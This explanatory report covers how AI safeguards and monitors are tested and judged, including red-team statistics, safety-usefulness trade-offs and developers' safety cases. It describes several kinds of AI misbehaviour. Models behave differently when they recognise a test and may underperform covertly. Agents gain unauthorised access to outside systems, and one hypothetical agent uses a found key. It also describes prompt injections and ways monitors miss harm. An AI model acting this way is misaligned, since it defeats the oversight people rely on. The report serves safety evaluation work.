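A red team that finds nothing may have faced strong safeguards or may have been weak itself. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging such evidence, recommends asking how thorough the search was before accepting a count of zero. Kaur proposes a positive control, which runs the same procedure on a system known to have the fault. For safeguards, the organisers could open a gap in the monitor on purpose and count how often red teams find it. If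 nine campaigns out of ten find such gaps, a campaign that finds nothing in the real safeguards is good evidence that they have no similar gap. If only two out of ten do, five independent campaigns would still all miss a real gap about a third of the time. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models for this purpose but almost never report the success rate.

A red team can also be stronger than the agent. People who know exactly how a monitor works and have weeks to study it may defeat it more often than an agent in production would. This makes the estimate too pessimistic, which is safer than the opposite error, though it may lead the company to restrict the agent unnecessarily. The red team's advantage shrinks as models improve, and human testers may not notice when a model overtakes them.

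Kaur shows that a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the two. All the failures could occur in situations that the test left out. A partial link gives a looser limit. Suppose 90% of the coding agent's opportunities to do harm resemble those in the test, and the other 10% involve tools that the testers never connected. If the failure rate on the tested kind is at most 1%, the overall rate could still be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

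Kaur compared two widely used sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The gap between tests and real use could well be wider for agents, since a realistic test has to reproduce the tools, permissions and length of the task as well as the wording of the request.

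### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, uses "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to distinguish testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour, for instance by behaving more safely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

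Developers measure how often a model suspects it is being tested by counting mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, or by looking for signs of this suspicion in the network's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave a figure of 20.6% for models from an experimental reinforcement-learning run.

Developers published more measurements in 2026 in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that, by an internal measurement, the model showed signs of considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Written mentions of being tested were about 30% more frequent than for Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and their phrasing than to a large change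 in how the model reasoned about tests. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported written awareness "significantly higher than in prior models". For Claude Mythos 5, it called the rates "significant, and not always verbalized", so counts based on written reasoning are too low. The percentages come from different tests and methods, so they don't form a single trend.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to change their behaviour, but only partly. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, described an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed passages showing this awareness from models' reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages. Neither change was complete. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar finding from Anthropic. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in that model, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly,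 and the effects on Anthropic's other tests were limited.

How much this distorts a result depends on which tests a model recognises. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and recognised a random 29% of them, testers would observe 71% of its misbehaviour and could correct for the difference. But Mythos Preview's clearest written cases of recognising a test came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and those designed to look like tests. If the model instead recognised 90% of the extreme scenarios, testers would observe only 10% of the misbehaviour that matters most.

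Outside assessors have begun to discount good results for this reason. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo Research's conclusion that, given GPT-6 Astra's higher awareness, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" of either alignment or misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised six days after publication, also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use without a major incident. Public use provides the realistic setting that tests lack, but it gives little evidence about a model that is waiting for a better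 opportunity to misbehave.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved how much harm a patient adversary can do. Singh compares the problem to the devices that made cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. The adversary in the proof is an attacker who interferes with an AI system, but the same reasoning covers a misaligned model, provided that it behaves exactly like a harmless one until approval and that nobody can revoke the approval. The expected extra harm is then:

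extra harmful events = *H* × (*v* − *p*) × *c*

Here *H* is the number of unobserved tasks after approval, *v* the chance of harm per task once the adversary is active, *p* the ordinary chance of harm, and *c* the chance that a harmless system would pass. With 10,000 tasks, *v* at 5%, *p* at 0.1% and *c* at 95%, the formula gives about 466 extra harmful events. Test length is not in the formula, so a longer test helps only if it also makes harmless systems fail more often. Monitoring the system after approval and being able to withdraw approval does help. In Singh's simulations, this cut violations by about two-thirds, but it also reduced the number of tasks the system carried out.

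Control tests are less exposed to this problem than alignment tests, because the red team supplies the hostile behaviour whether or not the model would have chosen it. But if the red team relies on the model itself to devise attacks, a model that held back would make the safeguards look better than they are. Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if Astra underperformed covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A red team can rely less on the model by using human experts or a different model, provided that they are as capable as the agent they stand in for. An AI monitor might also recognise a test, and its detection rate could then differ from its rate in deployment.

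### Why results expire

A new model may be more capable than the red team that tested the safeguards on the old one. Its harmful and harmless actions may also look different to the monitor, which would change both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

A developer can sometimes apply part of an earlier test result to a new model by comparing it with the old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. A similar comparison for safeguards would support the claim that the old red team was strong enough, but it would not show that the monitor evaluates the new model's actions equally well.

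UK AISI recommends testing again after significant model updates, the addition of tools such as web search, and advances made elsewhere, such as new agent software that makes an existing model more capable. A test result can therefore become outdated even if the developer has changed nothing. Tests can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

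Repairs to a safeguard require new tests too. If the blue team studies the 15 flaws that got through, improves the monitor and then repeats the same 300 attempts, it may well record no failures. The rule of three doesn't apply to that result, because the blue team built the repair around those attempts. It needs attempts it hasn't seen, and many of them if the improvement is small. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. With 300 new attempts after each change, a developer could find out whether a repair had fixed a major weakness, but probably not whether it had halved an already low failure rate.

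## The trade-off between safety and usefulness

A developer can raise the detection rate of almost any safeguard by making it block more of the agents' actions. If a monitor held every action until a person had reviewed it, few harmful actions would get through, but the agents would work no faster than their reviewers. A detection rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much useful work the developer gave up to reach it.

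A safety-usefulness curve shows how much useful work agents still do at each level of protection. Safety is the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards stop. Usefulness is the work agents get done with safeguards, as a share of what they would do without them. If coding agents complete 800 tasks without safeguards and 760 with a monitor, their usefulness is 95%. A tester could also measure usefulness by counting hours saved or, most simply, actions that go ahead without delay.

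### How a threshold moves a safeguard along the curve

Many monitors give each action a score for how suspicious it looks. The developer picks a threshold, and the system holds any action with a higher score until someone reviews it. A lower threshold catches harmful actions that look only slightly suspicious, but it also holds up more harmless ones. Each threshold gives one point on the safeguard's curve. A better monitor shifts the whole curve, so the safeguard can catch more harmful actions while holding up the same number of harmless ones.

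Suppose the software company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 10 are harmful attempts. Assume for now that reviewers always judge held actions correctly. The company is considering four settings.

| Setting | Harmful attempts missed | Actions held up | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5,000 | 70% | 99.5% |
| B | 1 | 20,000 | 90% | 98% |
| C | 1 | 50,000 | 90% | 95% |
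| D | 0.3 on average | 80,000 | 97% | 92% |

B misses no more harm than C and holds up 30,000 fewer actions, so a company that places any value on useful work would never choose C, however much it fears harm. A company willing to hold up 50,000 actions could instead apply B to a random half of the actions and D to the rest, and would then miss only 0.65 attempts on average.

The choice between A, B and D depends on how many extra holds the company will accept to prevent one more harm. Moving from A to B adds 15,000 holds and prevents two more harms, or 7,500 holds per harm. Moving from B to D adds 60,000 holds and prevents 0.7 more harms on average, or about 86,000 holds per harm. The second figure is higher because the harmful actions that B misses are the ones that look most like ordinary work.

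Anthropic has published two real points of this kind for Claude Code, its coding agent. In the agent's "auto mode", a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether a risky action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 10 in every million actions were harmful, as in the example, using the first stage alone would wrongly block about 78,000 more harmless actions for each additional harmful one it stopped. Anthropic chose to run both stages. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

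### Why the best setting is uncertain

A company can compare the settings by adding up what each one is expected to cost:

expected cost = *a* × *m* × *L* + *h* × *c* + *k*

Here *a* is the number of harmful attempts, *m* the share the safeguard misses, *L* the average loss from a missed attempt, *h* the number of holds, *c* the cost of one hold, and *k* the cost of running the safeguard. Suppose each hold takes two minutes of an engineer's time, worth $2. Suppose also that *k* is the same for every setting, so it can be left out. The table omits C because B dominates it.

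| Average loss per missed harm | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of D | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 | $161,500 | A |
| $50,000 | $160,000 | $90,000 | $175,000 | B |
| $1,000,000 | $3,010,000 | $1,040,000 | $460,000 | D |

The formula multiplies *a* by *L*, so a tenfold rise in attempts has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the loss from each. At a loss of $50,000 per attempt, going from 10 attempts to 100 makes D the cheapest setting. A is cheapest while *a* × *L* is below $150,000 a month, B from there to about $1.7 million, and D above that.

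The company can count its holds and estimate the cost of each, but it knows little about *a* or *L*. Its logs omit the attempts that the monitor missed. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure its own monitor's miss rate on open-ended real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also points out that blocking an action makes it harder to learn how the model would have acted otherwise.

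The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* gives a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day for the review OpenAI began after its agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. That figure leaves out any harm to the organisations whose systems the agents entered. At $2 per hold, $500,000 would pay for 250,000 holds, or about three months of setting D. The value of *a* × *L* at which D becomes the cheapest setting is only about eleven times the value at which A stops being the cheapest, and a company's estimate of *a* × *L* could easily be wrong by more than that.

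A developer has more control over *c*, the cost of a hold. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says that a false alarm therefore leads to a single retry. If this cut the cost of a hold from $2 to 2 cents, D would be cheaper than B whenever a missed harm cost more than about $1,700, instead of about $171,000. Reducing the cost of a hold can therefore justify a stricter setting even when the rate of harm is unknown.

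### What safeguards have cost OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring required extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varied substantially between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were half, the overall overhead would be 10%. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

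Monitoring can be expensive for a company whose staff use agents heavily. OpenAI says that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile now uses more than $7,000. A 20% overhead would add more than $120 and $1,400 a day, respectively, if monitoring coding agents adds the same percentage as monitoring the average workload. But OpenAI published the 20% figure without a detection rate, so readers can't tell how much the monitoring catches at that cost.

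The company gave no figure for its other costs, but it wrote that meeting stricter security standards in its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and then checked the workloads one by one. A significant number were still waiting in mid-August. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that its safety requirements slow model releases. For a company competing to release models, such delays may well matter more than the cost of computing.

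False alarms also use up people's attention. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that because of them, the company cannot page staff around the clock for every kind of work. Only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at night. Alerts about most other traffic page people only during working hours, so the same detection rate gives less protection outside those hours. Paging is switched off for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. False alarms about training can also interrupt the work itself, because under the August rules staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. An unnecessary pause in a large training run wastes far more than two minutes of an engineer's time, so both *c* and *L* differ between kinds of work.

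Monitoring in layers reduces costs. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets its cheap first-stage detectors to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms, because more expensive reviewers examine what the detectors flag. The company also sends those reviewers a random 5% of the activity that the detectors don't flag. This lets it roughly estimate how much the first stage misses, which it needs to know to choose a threshold.

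Limits on access involve the same trade-off, though they don't use a score or threshold. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex can read most files on a user's machine by default, because confining it to the project folder would break many ordinary workflows. This can leave files containing passwords or keys readable. The default settings also block network access, which prevents the agent from uploading private data but also from downloading software that the task needs.

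### How carefully people review an agent's requests

The example so far has assumed that reviewers always judge a held action correctly, but data from Claude Code suggest that they often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and nearly half of command-line users have written a standing rule that approves some commands in advance.

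Some of these users supervise differently, by interrupting the agent as it works. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupted it more often. Interrupting can save a task that is going wrong, but it helps less against an action that takes a second and cannot be undone.

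An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people approve requests without checking them. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.999% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to refuse. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

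The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default for many customers. A second comparison, of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, also favored auto mode. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

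These results greatly reduce the number of harms prevented in the example. Setting B holds 9 of the 10 harmful attempts, but if reviewers refuse only 13.6% of those, the company prevents about 1.2 harms. A stricter setting could also make the company less safe. Suppose reviewers refuse 17% of the harmful actions they review under A, where they see few requests, and 5% under D, where they see sixteen times as many. They would stop 1.2 of the 10 attempts under A and only 0.5 under D, so D would be both less safe and less useful. A curve that counts every held harmful action as a prevented harm doesn't show this effect.

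### How far to trust the curve

Even with careful reviewers, a safety-usefulness curve can mislead if it measures usefulness poorly. Testers choose the tasks, and a safeguard that barely slows an agent fixing small bugs may make it useless for work on a company's servers. Counts of real output can mislead too. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those customers chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway, and the count treats a one-line correction the same as a month's work. It also leaves out tasks that engineers stopped giving to agents because the safeguards kept interrupting the work.

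The safety axis shows an average, so it can hide rare disasters. A setting that misses one attempt in ten scores 90% whether the missed attempt would have cost the company $1,000 or leaked the weights of its best model. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, and it uses other agents to search for them.

When a single failure would be unacceptable, a developer can set a limit and choose the most useful setting within it, as the boiler's operators did. The limit can apply to *m*, which a red team can estimate without knowing *a*. If the company tolerates at most a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds, only D of the four settings qualifies, no matter how much the holds reduce usefulness.

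A single score that combines safety and usefulness hides this choice. *Monitoring monitorability*, a paper with a corresponding author at OpenAI, uses a score that multiplies the share of bad cases caught by the share of good cases passed. This is reasonable for comparing how easy models are to monitor, but if used to choose a threshold, it would rank D (0.892) just above B (0.882) regardless of how much a missed harm would cost.

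Counting by action is also a problem because an agent may do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI argues that when models work for hours or days, monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to follow what the model is trying to achieve over the whole run. A curve based on single actions could therefore look excellent even if the monitor missed most of the harm.

Results from different tests are also hard to compare. Anthropic has published four miss rates for auto mode: 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, 17% on the 52 real cases, 11% on the commands shown to the paid testers, and 7% on attacks devised by Apollo Research. The classifier changed between some tests, but the first two figures are for the same version, and the second is about three times the first. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

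Apollo's result puts auto mode at level 4 on the five-level scale. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish the matching false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell whether the classifier became better at recognising attacks or just became stricter, which would reduce misses but raise false alarms.

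In another outside test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, ten times each. None succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex. But even without extra safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models on average. Auto mode's classifier therefore had few attacks left to block, and the result mainly reflects the models' own behavior. The test also measured only safety, not usefulness.

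Still, a rough curve can show when one safeguard is dominated by another, meaning it is both less safe and more disruptive. If the tasks in a test make safeguards look 5% less disruptive than they are, the error affects both B and C, and B remains ahead. A company can therefore reject C without knowing *a*, *L* or *c*. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the classifier dominates approving routine requests one by one, which interrupted people more than the classifier would have and caught far less. However, this reasoning only works if the two safeguards miss similar kinds of harm. The six commands that the testers refused and auto mode allowed may matter more to some companies than the 800 it stopped, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

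## Safety cases and the developers' own risk reports

A developer that has tested its safeguards and chosen a setting still has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies in nuclear power and aviation do this in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope states which system and conditions the case covers, and the objectives state how much risk is acceptable. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them that it is safe.

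### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw the reasoning as a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. For the software company's coding agent, the top claim might be that the agent will not copy customer data off the company's servers. The narrower claims might be that the agent cannot reach the customer database, and that the monitor would stop the transfer if it did. As evidence that the agent cannot reach the database, the company might show that engineers tried to connect from the agent's account and failed every time.

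The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim. In this example, the argument would be that the engineers tried every route to the database. If it is written down, a reviewer can see that it is wrong, because on one run the agent used a colleague's key that it had found in a settings file, and tests from the agent's own account would not cover that route. A reviewer who had only the test results could easily miss the gap.

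*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of the safety case to British nuclear regulation in 1965. Elsewhere in energy, and in petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining its system as a whole. Safety cases make the company responsible for that examination. British regulations of 1992 required them for offshore energy installations, and the method later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

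There is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, and such evidence is hard to collect because serious accidents are rare. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider the method effective, while critics say it gives false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and review. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written to approve a decision already made.

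### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI and identified four kinds of argument. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives an example of what would defeat each one.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests that understated its abilities |
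| Control | The model might try, but the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | A kind of harmful action that the safeguards miss |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended | Harmful aims that did not show in tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe, and the developer relies on them | Advisers that are mistaken or misaligned themselves |

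The inability argument is the simplest to make, but it is the first to stop being available to developers as models improve. Clymer and colleagues intend the deference argument for systems much more powerful than today's, for which people may no longer be able to assess the evidence themselves. Developers that run capable agents today therefore have to rely mainly on control, trustworthiness or both.

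To make a control argument, a developer has to list the ways the agent could cause serious harm, including ways that involve no forbidden action. For each one, the developer must show how much of the relevant activity the safeguards cover and how often they fail against an opponent at least as capable as the agent. It must also show that a person or an automatic mechanism would stop an attempt before the damage became irreversible. The total risk has to fall below a limit the developer set beforehand. Finally, the developer has to state which changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards would invalidate the argument.

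In 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which outlined arguments it might use in a safety case for a model more capable than any it then had. Only one of the three sketches is a control argument. Another uses interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity, as evidence that the model is not planning sabotage, and the third is based on the claim that training gave the model no incentive to acquire such aims.

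The UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in the same year. Its researchers wrote a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough at cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk. The template splits that claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. The institute's 2025 sketch of a control safety case has similar layers, but it uses red-team results to argue that the safeguards around an agent are sufficient.

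### From an attempt to a catastrophe

An argument that combines trustworthiness with control can take the form of a chain of probabilities. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that its model will attempt something catastrophic in a given year. The monitor would miss 10% of such attempts, and the other safeguards, such as limits on network access, would fail to stop 20% of the missed ones in time. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then:

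1% × 10% × 20% = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

The 20% applies only to attempts that have already got past the monitor, so the developer cannot estimate it by testing the network limits alone. Whatever defeats the monitor may defeat the limits too. An agent with a stolen key, for example, could look like an engineer to the monitor and also get through the network controls. If the limits stop none of the attempts the monitor misses, the yearly chance rises fivefold to 0.1%, with no change in the monitor.

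The chain also depends on the developer stopping every attempt its monitor catches. If 5% of caught attempts caused damage before anyone reacted, they would add 1% × 90% × 5% = 0.045% a year, more than double the original estimate. A monitor that reviews actions after they happen could well have this weakness.

The 1% estimate lowers the result the most, dividing the risk by 100, while the monitor and the other safeguards together divide it by 50. It also has the least evidence behind it, since nobody has observed enough catastrophic attempts to count them. A pure control argument would replace it with 100%, leaving a 2% chance of catastrophe.

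To illustrate a possible objective, Buhl and colleagues suggest treating a risk as unacceptable if an event that kills 1,000 people or more has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening per year. If a successful attempt would cause such an event, the 0.02% in the example is 2,000 times too high. Even with the 1% estimate, meeting the objective would require safeguards that let through no more than about one attempt in 100,000. By the rule of three, a red team would have to make about 300,000 independent attempts without success to show this, more than Kaur considers feasible.

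### Anthropic's ratings from 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic has published its safety arguments in a series of reports. When it released the first, a pilot, in October 2025, the company knew of no other developer that had published a complete case of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing significantly to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not completely negligible. The pilot mainly covers Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the work began.

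The team chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that Anthropic had met a limit set in advance, when the team was only describing what it believed the existing risk to be. The label is modest and accurate, but without a preset limit the report could not fail in the way a safety case can, because if the team had found a higher risk, it would have reported a higher rating.

The pilot's rating was based mainly on two claims about the model itself. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Clymer and colleagues call such arguments trustworthiness and inability arguments, respectively. Bowman's team didn't consider them sufficient alone, so it also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one, taking safeguards into account.

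Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and METR both reviewed the pilot, with access to non-public evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. Both reviews accepted the rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence for it. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticism and thought more time would have settled some of the remaining disagreements.

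In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In the sabotage chapter of its general risk report from the same month, the company emphasized evidence about its models' alignment. It began with reasons to expect little misalignment: its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers had in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. It then discussed the results of its alignment tests.

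METR objected mainly to those tests, because of the evaluation awareness described earlier. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR again had access to the unredacted report and other material. Anthropic revised the document during the review, and METR reviewed the 3 March version separately. METR also promised to publish another review if the final public text contained changes that affected its opinion.

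METR was more critical of a different part of the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes, which METR (2026) covered in an updated review. The objection concerns the effects of AI speeding up research, not whether safeguards would stop a misaligned agent, so it does not count against the sabotage rating, but it does show that METR was willing to publicly reject one of Anthropic's arguments.

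The next report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic's staff used heavily as an autonomous agent. The company rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The argument has the same form as the chain above. It estimates the chance that the model will attempt a harmful action and the chance that an attempt will succeed despite monitoring and security.

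By page count, most of the evidence still concerned the model, with about 23 pages on its training, abilities and aims and about 12 on monitoring and security. But some of the older evidence had weakened. Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger than those between previous releases. Its deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models had involved only much less capable ones. Anthropic also acknowledged that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration, so limited access could not rule any of them out.

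The evidence about safeguards also had gaps. Anthropic had not measured how well it detects training tasks that reward bad behaviour, and it knew it had missed some. Three days after publication, it clarified that a red-team exercise on its training monitor had covered one key component, not the full system. Brundage and colleagues draw this kind of distinction when they warn of abstraction error. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they created significant risk at the model's level of capability, but said they reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

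More capable models arrived within months. In June, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 initially described the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. The error was only editorial, but readers could not tell from the evidence which term was right, because neither had a stated probability range.

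By August, Anthropic's intended rating had risen from "very low" to "low". That month's 186-page risk report covers Mythos 5 and an internal model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In a later system card, Anthropic explains that it raised the rating because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations increased its uncertainty. The change was therefore a response to those incidents rather than to any new measurement of the safeguards.

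### How the August argument depends on detection

The August report is the most formal of the series. In it, Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, a model copying its own weights, and interference with decisions in major governments. Anthropic separates misalignment it has observed from misalignment it might have missed. It also distinguishes aims a model would pursue in every situation from behaviour that appears only in certain situations.

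The central claim is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic has seen no signs of severe hidden aims, and if models cannot hide such aims well, the lack of signs is good evidence that they have none.

Months of use without warning signs are strong evidence that a model is safe only if a model with harmful hidden aims would probably have shown signs of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before anyone uses a model, that it has such aims, and that a harmless model would never raise this suspicion. If a model with hidden aims had a 90% chance of showing signs of them during those months, seeing none would lower the chance of hidden aims from 10% to about 1%. If it had only a 10% chance of showing signs, seeing none would lower the chance only to about 9%.

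Some of the signs of hidden aims would have to come from the same monitors that are meant to stop an attempt, so the estimates of the model's aims and of the safeguards could both be wrong for the same reason. In April, Anthropic listed tests of covert capabilities as evidence for both estimates. As an extreme case, suppose a single detection rate determines both whether the developer notices hidden aims and whether it catches a harmful attempt. If that rate is 90%, the chance that the model has hidden aims and that the monitor would miss an attempt is about 0.1%. If it is 50%, the chance is about 2.6%, or 24 times as high. A developer that corrected the monitor's miss rate but not its estimate of the model's aims would expect only a fivefold increase.

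Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards varies with the kind of misalignment. It thinks they would likely prevent catastrophic harm if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain situations. It bases this on the argument from repetition described earlier and on the expectation that staff would respond once they noticed an attempt. For a model that pursues hidden harmful aims everywhere, the company says only that prevention is somewhat likely, and it relies mainly on such a model being very unlikely to exist.

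But AI control is meant to guard against models with consistent hidden aims. Anthropic's August argument therefore rests mainly on its models being trustworthy and limited in their ability to deceive, with control as a second line of defence. That assessment of today's models may be right, but the argument does not show that the safeguards would be sufficient if the assessment were wrong, and Anthropic does not claim that it does.

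Outside reviewers of this argument also had less material than before. METR's reviewers assessed the August chapter on misalignment from the report alone, whereas for the pilot and for Opus 4.6 they had seen unredacted text and other evidence. Anthropic decides what to remove from its public reports, for instance to avoid helping people misuse a model or to protect commercial secrets. In April it said it would ask every reviewer with access to the redacted text whether the redactions were appropriate. thezvi, who was sceptical of the reports at first, came to value them because they disclosed mistakes Anthropic could have kept to itself.

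### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has proposed applying safety cases earlier, while a model is still in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls such a case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

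The early guidelines contain practical requirements for such documentation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would check training tasks with AI agents and by hand, so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. They would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop at set thresholds. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looked good might learn to hide what it was doing.

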